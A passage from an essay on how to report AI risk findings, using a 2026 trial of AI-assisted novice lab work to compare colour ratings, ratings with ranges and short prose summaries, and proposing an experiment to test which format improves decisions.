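A randomized trial published in 2026 can be used to compare the formats. Hong and colleagues tested whether AI models from mid-2025 help novices with laboratory work, which is close to the question behind OpenAI's High ratings in biology. Among the 153 participants, 5.2% of those with AI help completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. If the groups were about equal in size, this was four people against five. The researchers also estimated that AI help improved success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

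Someone has to choose the limits that turn this into a color. Suppose green means that AI multiplies success by less than 1.25, amber means 1.25 to 2, and red means more than 2.

| Format | What the reader gets |
|---|---|
| Color | Amber |
| Color with a range | Amber: success multiplied by 1.4 (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62, from green to red) |
| Two sentences | In a trial with 153 novices, AI models from mid-2025 did not increase the share who completed the core laboratory sequence (5.2% with AI, 6.6% without). On a typical task, AI may have multiplied success by about 1.4, but the results are compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to a large benefit, and they don't cover newer models. |

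A reader who sees only the color cannot tell that the assessor had to choose between two results. An honest assessor would have chosen green based on the completion rates, or amber based on the estimate for a typical task.

If the range contains 95% of the probability, and the probability follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the true effect has about a 37% chance of being green, a 50% chance of being amber and a 13% chance of being red, so the amber rating is about as likely to be wrong as right. A reader who sees only the color and the range still doesn't learn that the models are from mid-2025, which may be the most important fact for someone deciding about a model released in 2026.

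The two sentences contain this fact and both results. They take perhaps 20 seconds to read, which is reasonable for one important finding, but reading that much for every entry in a register of 95 risks would take about half an hour. A register could give the color and range for every entry and add sentences for those that need a decision.

None of the formats determines what a developer should do. A 13% chance of a large effect could justify safeguards if the harm would be severe enough, and a developer might also worry that newer models help more. But a manager can make this argument only if the summary includes the 13% or the range behind it.

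### Do better formats lead to better decisions?

Krisper finds little or no evidence that matrices work, and counts Talbot's defense of them as argument, not measurement. Critics of matrices also have little direct evidence that their alternatives improve decisions. Their proofs and examples show that probabilities and losses preserve more information, but a manager may still ignore or misunderstand it. Murray and colleagues did not test whether a company given their estimates makes better choices than one given a capability level. The flood and wildfire experiments are only indirect evidence about decisions at work.

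A fair test would have to track the decisions people make with each format. A large company could give similar departments the same findings and budget, then randomly assign each one a colored matrix, a repaired matrix or a loss exceedance curve. Independent analysts could then estimate how much expected loss each department's spending had removed, since waiting for actual disasters would take too long. They should also record how long each department took to decide. Defenders of the matrix cite speed as one of its main benefits, and a curve that took three times as long to discuss might not be worth the extra time for minor risks.
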